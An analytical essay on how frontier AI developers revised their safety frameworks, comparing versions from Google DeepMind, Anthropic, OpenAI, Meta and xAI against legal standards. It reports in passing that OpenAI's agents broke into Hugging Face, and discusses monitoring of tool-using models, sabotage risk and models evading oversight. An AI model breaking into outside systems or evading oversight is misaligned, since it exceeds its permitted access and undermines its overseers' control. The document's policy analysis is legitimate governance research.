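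Since OpenAI has already considered the possibility, the supplementation test requires it to review the situation but not necessarily to revise the framework. The review should consider both which of OpenAI's safeguards the release has made less useful and whether the release gives attackers new abilities that other safeguards must now withstand.

The Corps also argued in *Hughes River* that the harm would happen anyway, and it lost partly because it had not answered specific evidence to the contrary. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards should likewise have to explain how much its own model would add to the danger, and respond to experts who think it would add a lot.

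A developer without a clause like OpenAI's would probably have to amend its framework before lowering its safeguards, and California's 30-day disclosure rule would then require it to publish and justify the amendment. Oddly, a developer with such a clause in its statutory framework could lower its safeguards without changing the text, so the rule would not apply. OpenAI has put its clause in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, where it must acknowledge an adjustment only because it has promised to.

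SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". The act therefore still covers a risk even if people can get similar help from a rival's model. OpenAI would still have to manage that risk under its statutory framework, although it would decide for itself which safeguards were sufficient.

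A signatory to the EU Code would have to assess its framework early if it had reasonable grounds to believe that a rival's release had materially undermined the framework, although the Code's examples of such grounds don't include a rival's release. The signatory would struggle to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless competitor, because the Code requires frameworks to be at least state of the art.

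### What carries over

Three parts of the NEPA model would work for AI developers without a court to apply them. One is the test of significance, in which a developer would ask whether new information undermines an assumption behind a commitment in a way that the framework's own procedures cannot correct. The developer would also ask whether this matters to training or release decisions it has not yet made.

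A developer could also record a decision not to revise its framework. When the Corps decided against a second supplement for the Elk Creek Dam, its regulations required it to write an information report and file it with the Environmental Protection Agency. A developer's report could be a few pages long. It would identify the new information and the assumption in question, list the reviewers and their qualifications, and explain why the framework could stay the same. It should also state what further evidence would change that conclusion. The developer should finish the report before its next major decision, so that the review can still affect the outcome.

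Neither California law nor OpenAI's own rules provide for such a record. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update, but makes no similar promise about an assessment that leads to no update. California could ask developers to send these records to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The Legislature has exempted those summaries from public records requests. A similar exemption would let developers be frank, but the public would then depend on the office to notice a poor explanation.

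The duty to watch for new information also applies to AI developers, but they need a stronger version of it. In the NEPA cases, outsiders such as state biologists and a fisheries professor often supplied the crucial facts. Read narrowly, the duty requires an agency to consider only information that outsiders bring to it or that it comes across in its normal work. Under that reading, an AI developer could have gone a week without knowing about the Hugging Face break-in and not been at fault. Much of the important evidence is in the developer's own logs, where outsiders can't find it.

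OpenAI's new monitoring system gives some idea of the resources this duty would require. The company now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

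Public comment and judicial review do not carry over to AI safety frameworks. An agency that finds new information significant must normally publish a draft supplement and respond to comments, and opponents can ask a judge to stop the project in the meantime. A developer can rewrite its framework in private and then publish it, so outsiders can object only once the new text is in force. They must also work out what has changed before they can object.

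## What makes a change material, and what makes it a weakening

Anyone comparing two versions of a framework will find dozens of differences and must decide which are material. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a "material modification" but doesn't define the phrase. The law's definition of a frontier model uses similar words, counting the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Fine-tuning is routine, so this suggests a fairly low bar. But changing a model is not much like changing a document, and a court might give the similar wording little weight.

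"Material" could have the meaning it has in US securities law, where a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given everything else the investor knows. A change to a framework would then be material if a reasonable reader of the whole document would consider it important. The act's wording gives this reading some support, because the act refers to a modification of the framework as a whole and forbids "materially false or misleading" statements, a phrase familiar from securities cases.

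The alternative is to ask whether the change alters what any single commitment requires. For example, Microsoft's move from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it once a year clearly altered a commitment, but a reader of the whole document might not have cared.

The whole-document test lets a developer make twenty small changes over five versions, none of them important enough to report. The commitment test catches each of them, but it makes almost every revision material, and if a developer had to justify every altered clause, the serious changes could be hard to find in a long list. It can also miss changes that readers care about, such as deleting the explanation of why a threshold was safe, because no commitment would change.

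### Six ways to change a commitment

Zhu uses the commitment test and describes it as narrower than the statute's test because it applies to individual commitments. It is narrower only in that sense, since more changes will usually count as material under it than under a reading of the whole document.

A sentence counts as a commitment if the company, or a named role within it, is the subject and the sentence states what it will do, intends to do, may do or does as a standing practice. Descriptions of the risks and reports of past tests don't count. A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. Suppose a framework contained this invented commitment: "Before each release, an outside laboratory will test the model for biological risk. We will publish the results and withhold any model that scores above 50%." A developer could weaken it in six ways:

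| Dimension | Weaker wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | "Before each major release" |
| Threshold or trigger | "any model that scores above 70%" |
| Actor | "our own staff will test the model" |
| Obligation strength | "an outside laboratory may test the model" |
| Disclosure scope | "publish a summary of the results" |
| Consequence | "add safeguards to any model that scores above 50%" |

Zhu ranks the strength of obligations in four levels. The strongest includes "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense statements of practice. Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Replacing "must" with "will" is not material, because both are at the same level. The levels measure how firmly a company words a commitment, which may differ from what a court would enforce. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court declined to enforce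 a plan which stated that an area "will be monitored".

Whether removing an item from a list is material depends on how the list is introduced. If a company promises to test for dangerous abilities "including" cyberattacks, Zhu treats dropping cyberattacks as material, because the listed items are part of the commitment even though the list isn't exhaustive. A company can normally drop items introduced by "for example", "e.g." or "such as" without a material change, because they only illustrate a rule that still stands.

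To compare two versions, Zhu takes each commitment in the old one and looks for the passage on the same subject in the new one, even if the company has moved or reworded it. Zhu then classifies the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu classifies a commitment in the new version with no predecessor as added.

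Zhu considered simpler methods. Counting every edit would have given a corrected comma the same weight as a dropped safeguard. Tracking only words such as "will" and "may" would have missed most of the material changes. Scoring each version against an outside standard, as Stelling and colleagues did, measures how good a framework is but can miss changes to commitments the standard doesn't cover.

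### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Zhu traced 33 commitments from version 2.0 to version 3.0 and found 32 material changes. DeepMind weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened seven and added eight.

In one weakening, Google DeepMind changed its capability threshold (or "critical capability level") for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) set it at a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

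The removal of "can" may matter more than the removal of the figure, though it is harder to notice. A model that could double the pace of research no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used it to speed research up. DeepMind does set earlier "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model is getting close. The baseline also no longer has dates, so if AI makes research faster every year, those faster years could become part of the "historical rates" against which DeepMind measures the next acceleration.

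Zhu codes this as a weakening, although version 2.0 introduced the figure with "e.g.", so it would normally be dispensable under the rule on lists. The coding still seems right because "substantially" is vague and the figure was the only indication of how much acceleration DeepMind had in mind. The removal of the dates and of "can" would be material even if the figure had stayed.

The second change was to safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risks are low enough. Version 2.0 stated that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". (Red-teaming means having testers attack the model or its safeguards.) In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The commitment fell two rungs on the ladder, from "will" to "may", and its trigger changed from DeepMind's testing and analysis to what it observes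 after release. DeepMind also firmly committed to submitting any material update for internal review, but it can avoid that review by not making an update.

DeepMind's change to its governance is not a clear-cut weakening. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score because of this change, and Zhu uses it as a model example of a weakening. But version 2.0 introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so the names were illustrations by Zhu's own rule, and DeepMind never promised that any particular council would approve anything.

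Other changes to the same passage of version 2.0 are better evidence of a weakening. The sentence that named the councils also required internal approval of the plan DeepMind makes when a model nears a threshold. Version 3.0 still calls for a plan but doesn't mention approval. The next sentence in version 2.0 stated that the AGI Safety Council "will periodically review the implementation of the Framework", and version 3.0 assigns that review to unnamed governance bodies.

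The fourth change lets DeepMind consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough for a release. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, a DeepMind release probably adds little risk, according to version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. They are right about release decisions, but version 2.0 already let DeepMind adjust its recommended protection against theft if a model was no more capable than others that were widely available.

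DeepMind also loosened that older provision. In version 2.0, the models used for comparison had to be ones that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, they only need to have weaker security, which makes them easier to steal.

Strict safeguards achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere, but if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. OpenAI attached conditions to its similar clause, such as staying more protective than the rival, but DeepMind attached none of these conditions.

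DeepMind described version 3.0 more favourably in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it the company's "most comprehensive approach yet". They announced a new threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, and they extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that can accelerate AI research. Both changes strengthen the framework. Flynn and colleagues also wrote that DeepMind had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment, but they did not mention the lost figure, the optional updates to safety cases, the councils or the comparison with competitors.

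They also left out some improvements. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case before "general availability", while version 3.0 requires one before external deployments, which would include a limited release to selected customers. Version 3.0 also added a requirement to update the framework at least once a year. These omissions make it harder to argue that the authors were simply hiding weakenings, though they left out more weakenings than improvements.

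### What version 3.1 changed

The next revision, by contrast, mostly strengthened or added commitments. Of the 27 material changes that Zhu found, ten strengthened commitments, eleven added new ones and six weakened or removed them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced "tracked capability levels", which require assessment and safeguards when a model could cause significant but not yet severe harm. There are two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight. For the existing misuse thresholds, DeepMind recommended stronger security to protect models from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

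In version 3.0, DeepMind would accept the risk from a model that had crossed a threshold "if, for example," its safeguards and security were adequate. Version 3.1 made a less visible strengthening by deleting "for example", so the conditions are no longer just illustrations.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the new version a meaningful improvement but finds its new governance section thin. The section says that DeepMind has allocated responsibilities and set up escalation procedures, but it doesn't identify who can block a release. DeepMind also did not restore the "2x" figure, the firm duty to update safety cases, or the names of the councils.

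Version 3.1 also contains a change that its changelog doesn't list. The framework "will be updated at least once a year" under version 3.0, but only "reviewed at least once a year" under version 3.1. DeepMind replaced a duty to revise with a duty to review, which is a material change by Zhu's definition and clearly a weakening. It was probably also a sensible correction, because a company that must publish a new version every year will make changes just to meet the deadline. Version 3.0 was also inconsistent, since DeepMind went on to write that it "may" change its thresholds and tests after the yearly assessment.

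### Where the codes mislead

Relocation is the hardest outcome to interpret, because Zhu groups relocated commitments with weakened ones regardless of where they went. When Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework, they lost detail but became enforceable in California. A move in the other direction would free a company from a legal duty even if it copied every word. A regulator should therefore treat a move out of the legally binding document as a weakening, and a move into it as a possible weakening only if the commitment loses detail.

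Some changes tighten one part of a commitment and loosen another. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework required safety-case reviews for "large scale" internal deployments of models that had crossed the research thresholds. Version 3.1 requires them for "high-risk" deployments, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. A small, high-risk deployment now needs a review, while a company-wide one that DeepMind considers low-risk no longer does.

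Zhu codes any such change as a weakening and flags it as mixed. This means the coder doesn't have to decide whether the gain outweighs the loss, and it stops a developer from hiding a loss behind a gain. But it also biases the totals towards weakening. Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed across all the companies, and leaving them out lowers the overall share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. For a single revision, reporting the gain and the loss separately is more informative.

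A developer may also raise or drop a threshold because it was badly set. Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could drastically cut the cost of cyberattacks on organisations with limited security. DeepMind noted that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, and that it had chosen its thresholds to be conservative. In version 3.0 it kept only one cyber threshold, for models that add enough to high-impact attacks to cause harm on a severe scale. This could well be what Flynn and colleagues meant by sharpening. The change is coded as a loss either way, because the codes cover only what a commitment requires, not whether it was wise.

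Finally, a company can loosen its text without changing its practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might even strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. DeepMind, for example, does more outside testing than its framework commits it to. Version 3.1 of the framework provides only that the company "may engage relevant external actors" where appropriate, but the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing of the model, including for biological and chemical risks.

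The looser text still matters because DeepMind could drop outside testing for its next model without modifying its framework, so SB 53's duty to publish and justify a modification would not apply. A company's good practice is some evidence that it did not loosen its text to do less, but it does not bind the company to keep it up.

### Learning or dilution

A change weakens a framework if it reduces what the developer has committed to do. A weakening makes the public less safe only if the developer then does less and what it stops doing was useful. For example, a company that drops a test that no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones has weakened its framework, but it may have freed its staff for better work.

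How much leeway developers deserve depends partly on what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues argue that flexible wording may be appropriate when a framework guides a company's own learning, but is a problem when outsiders use the framework to hold the company to account. California and the EU now rely on frameworks for accountability. Frameworks can still guide learning, but this reliance is a reason to expect developers to show what they learned.

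The most direct evidence would come from applying both versions of the framework to the same models. If both lead to the same decisions, the weakening has made no practical difference so far. If a model has crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the developer has exempted it from safeguards and should have to explain why. The court in the Arkansas irrigation case similarly compared the environmental effects of the old and new designs instead of counting the changes. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for AI models because they lack the test results, but the developer can, and so could a regulator with access to them.

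The developer's reasons should also address the particular commitment and rest on evidence from before the change. For a raised biology threshold, that evidence might be a trial in which models passed the old test but gave novices no real help. A general remark that the science is evolving is not enough, because it would justify almost any change. Stelling and colleagues are most concerned about unexplained changes close to a high-stakes release. A company that finds a flaw in its threshold the week its new model crosses it may be right, since people examine the threshold most closely then, but it needs better evidence than a company that found the flaw a year earlier.

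Replacing what was removed also counts in the developer's favour. DeepMind's tracked capability level for weapons of mass destruction, for instance, triggers assessment and safeguards before a model reaches the more severe threshold. Honest mistakes should leave some thresholds too strict and others too lenient, so a developer that only finds its thresholds too strict is probably not just correcting errors. DeepMind's record is mixed. Version 3.0 of its framework mostly loosened existing commitments, and version 3.1 mostly tightened them.

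By these standards, the change from yearly updates to yearly reviews looks like learning, because the old wording had an obvious defect. The narrower cyber threshold plausibly reflects learning too, though DeepMind gave only a general reason for it. The case that the new research threshold reflects learning is weaker. The "2x" figure may have been impossible to measure, which would be a respectable reason to replace it, but DeepMind didn't give that reason or offer another measure in version 3.0 or the announcement. That reason also wouldn't explain why DeepMind removed "can".

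## What Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not protect them well enough. This is the best-known weakening of a safety framework. People still disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, partly because they disagree about what it had promised.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

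In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels, including their safeguards, largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover.

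The promise also had an exception, which GovAI traces through the early versions. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but added steps to try first. If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve "interim measures". These had to provide the same level of assurance but could be quicker or simpler, such as blocking the model's answers on a dangerous subject. Anthropic would withdraw a model or stop training stronger ones only if interim measures were not enough. This is sensible in itself, since there is little point in a pause when a narrower fix would do. But the executives who stood to lose from a pause also decided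 whether the interim measures were good enough.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception, which no longer required an emergency. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it listed the places where it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy extended the interval from three months to six. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold margin in scale between its models and the danger level, and the new policy dropped that figure. Both changes had decent reasons, because rushed tests tend to be poor and nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Still,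 relaxing a rule after missing it improves a company's compliance record without making the company any safer. In another case, Anthropic changed its practice instead, and began tracking tests that had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company had models at the current one. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), thresholds do not group neatly into levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list each time the company upgraded its safeguards. The old commitment resembled the EU Code's requirement for a risk tier that no model has reached yet, and would have made it harder for Anthropic to reach a new level without a plan.

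Version 2.2 changed one footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly from the attackers the standard covers, meaning employees under the control of a very capable government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It took effect on 14 May 2025, and on 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

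Anthropic argued that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable but has a gap, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic made the change openly, with an announcement, an explanation and a marked-up copy. But a developer needs its best evidence when it first has to rely on a standard in a release, and Anthropic loosened this one eight days before that point.

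### Version 3.0

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced that language with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the measures on the second list "unilaterally".

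Anthropic's main argument is that stopping is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and to influence anyone. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic added that, under the old policy, it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the tests turned out to be ambiguous, and governments moved more slowly than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet passing them does not show that the risk is high. Even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Some of the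 higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, describes its top security level for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which is to its credit because few outsiders would have noticed.

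In place of the pause, version 3.0 introduced two new documents. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that explanation depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with dates. Anthropic makes these goals public and grades its own progress, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

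One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The result covers only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged its own success.

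### What Anthropic gave up

GovAI's view of version 3.0 was rather negative at first but became more positive. It stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place and weakened only its promises about future ones. GovAI thinks the company had three choices. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else. GovAI prefers the third because it considers an honest policy better than a commitment the company won't follow.

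This reading of the safeguards seems right, but it leaves out that version 3.0 also dropped a duty that was about to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty, keeping only a higher threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, and the Risk Reports continue that work.

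Critics of the change had understood the pledge as unconditional. GovAI accepts that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and that some people now have less confidence in Anthropic's other commitments. GovAI is less worried, partly because it never thought a pause was likely and partly because of the exception. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied" commitments to pause the biggest change in that version. The critics object to the word "implied" because Anthropic had put the promise in the first sentence of its policy.

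The exception shows that the pledge was never unconditional, but the old policy required Anthropic to stop when it didn't know what its rivals were doing, and the new one lets it continue. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop unless it found that another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.4, it has to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

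GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned more. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry should slow down.

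### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that the company remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it. Zhu traced 61 commitments through this revision and found only five material changes. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the current text, a model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few specialists in the world with the necessary expertise.

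Version 3.4 was still the current policy in November. It requires Anthropic to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, Anthropic had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. The company said it made the change because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing workforce. Anthropic must also now disclose when it redacts a public report.

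The most important change in version 3.4 was to the threshold for automated research. A model or group of models reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

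Anthropic had now adjusted this definition twice since February. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds research up but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down by as much. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may stay steady. The rule fits that purpose, but if AI were doing most of the research just to keep the pace constant, the company's staff might lose track of much of the work without the threshold being crossed.

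Version 3.4 also took effect at an awkward time, on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, just short of the factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

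On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined the threshold was met. According to Zinner, the company based this on its forecasts for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on measurements of its existing models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

This sequence makes it harder to believe that Anthropic was moving the threshold to avoid reaching it, because a company with that aim would probably not have declared it met four months later on the basis of a forecast. It also gives some support to an argument, reported by GovAI from the time of version 3.0, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a high threshold crossed, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. On this argument, the company now finds it easier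 to be frank because a declaration has fewer consequences.

Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have needed at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic would have had to restrict training until it had that security or an adequate substitute. Under version 3.4, the company must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It must also report on the results, with an outside review, but it does not have to stop. These duties are very different, though the comparison is imperfect because the November decision concerned future models and the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do. It is still the closest thing so far to a test of both versions on the same facts.

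### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models.

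So Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its old pledge, for the kind of reason the pledge had named. Its defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that the company did not loosen the text to do less. It also complicates the collective action argument, because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled. Nolan reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a longer pause.

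A voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a commitment would, because Amodei did not have to name a standard that the model's security must meet before training starts, and Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. He also proposed that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Like the two lists in version 3.0, these figures set one standard for the industry and a lower one that Anthropic will meet alone.

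### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once, replacing the December 2023 "beta" with version 2 in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes. OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten.

In the beta, OpenAI graded each model's risk from low to critical and could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Version 2 has only High and Critical levels, and OpenAI can deploy a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both versions allow OpenAI to deploy a dangerous model once it has added adequate safeguards, but the standard for those safeguards changed. The beta described what medium risk looked like in each category, whereas under version 2 OpenAI decides case by case what counts as sufficient. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework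 and left it to its other policies.

One lapsed commitment that received less attention was OpenAI's promise in the beta to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu finds that version 2 keeps only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and that none of the twelve changelog items mentions the change. OpenAI could now refuse a government's request for access without departing from its framework, though it may well have continued to give outsiders access.

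Version 2 also narrows the assessment requirement for derived models, such as smaller "distilled" models that learn from a larger one. They need a new assessment only if their abilities have increased to an unexpectedly significant degree. This avoids pointless work when a smaller model is plainly weaker than one OpenAI has already assessed, but noticing an unexpected increase requires some testing.

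The collection that Zhu completed in September 2026 contains no later version. OpenAI had promised a rewrite the month before, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a clause on adjusting its safeguards after a rival's release in version 2 of its framework, and announced the change. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own versions of the clause. The three differ mainly in what a company must find out about its rivals and in whether that finding loosens or tightens its duties.

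| Framework | What the developer finds about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Another developer is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, and would press for regulation |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |
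| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Other public models have similar abilities and weak safeguards | DeepMind may count this when judging its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All rivals with highly capable models have contained the risk | Anthropic must match them, and delay if necessary |

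OpenAI's clause has the best protections against abuse because the company has to announce any adjustment, which lets others dispute it. But if several developers had such clauses, one careless release could justify a round of reductions, with each company keeping its safeguards just a little more protective than the last company's.

Anthropic's current clauses avoid that problem because they can only add to its duties. But its duty to match its competitors depends on what "all" of them do, so a single competitor with a highly capable model and poor safeguards is enough to remove it. A third clause commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs about the same. GovAI hopes other companies will copy this clause.

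Anthropic's two duties to delay could soon apply. They cover only "highly capable" models, and Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met that threshold. If it concluded that it had a clear lead, its policy would require it to delay until it could make a strong argument for safety.

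### Meta's release rule

In 2026, Meta revised its Frontier AI Framework, changing the instruction for a model at the high risk threshold from "Do not release" in version 1.1 to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2. This sounds more alarming than Anthropic's change. Meta recorded it in the framework's changelog.

Both versions let Meta release a dangerous model once it has made the model safer, so the old rule was less absolute than it sounded. Under that rule, Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a small research team and work on mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate, at which point it could release the model. The old text also suited a company that often published its models' weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards. A flat ban makes less sense for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can keep the safeguards in place.

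Changing "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" still weakens the framework, because it moves the default from refusal to deployment. Meta's staff used to have to show that the risk had fallen to moderate before release, whereas now the argument is about which mitigations are enough. That could matter a good deal when a launch date is close and the evidence is unclear.

Meta also added far more commitments than any other company. Zhu counts 57 new ones, along with 13 that Meta strengthened and 11 that it weakened, removed or relocated. By number, this was an improvement, but the count gives a promise to keep a record the same weight as the rule on releasing high-risk models, so it doesn't show whether the framework became stronger overall. Meta may have added some of the commitments more because SB 53 requires frameworks to cover certain topics than because its own views changed.

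### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI has revised its framework four times and published no account of any of the revisions. The first, between two drafts in February 2025, contained a single material change. The other three contained 34, 9 and 44.

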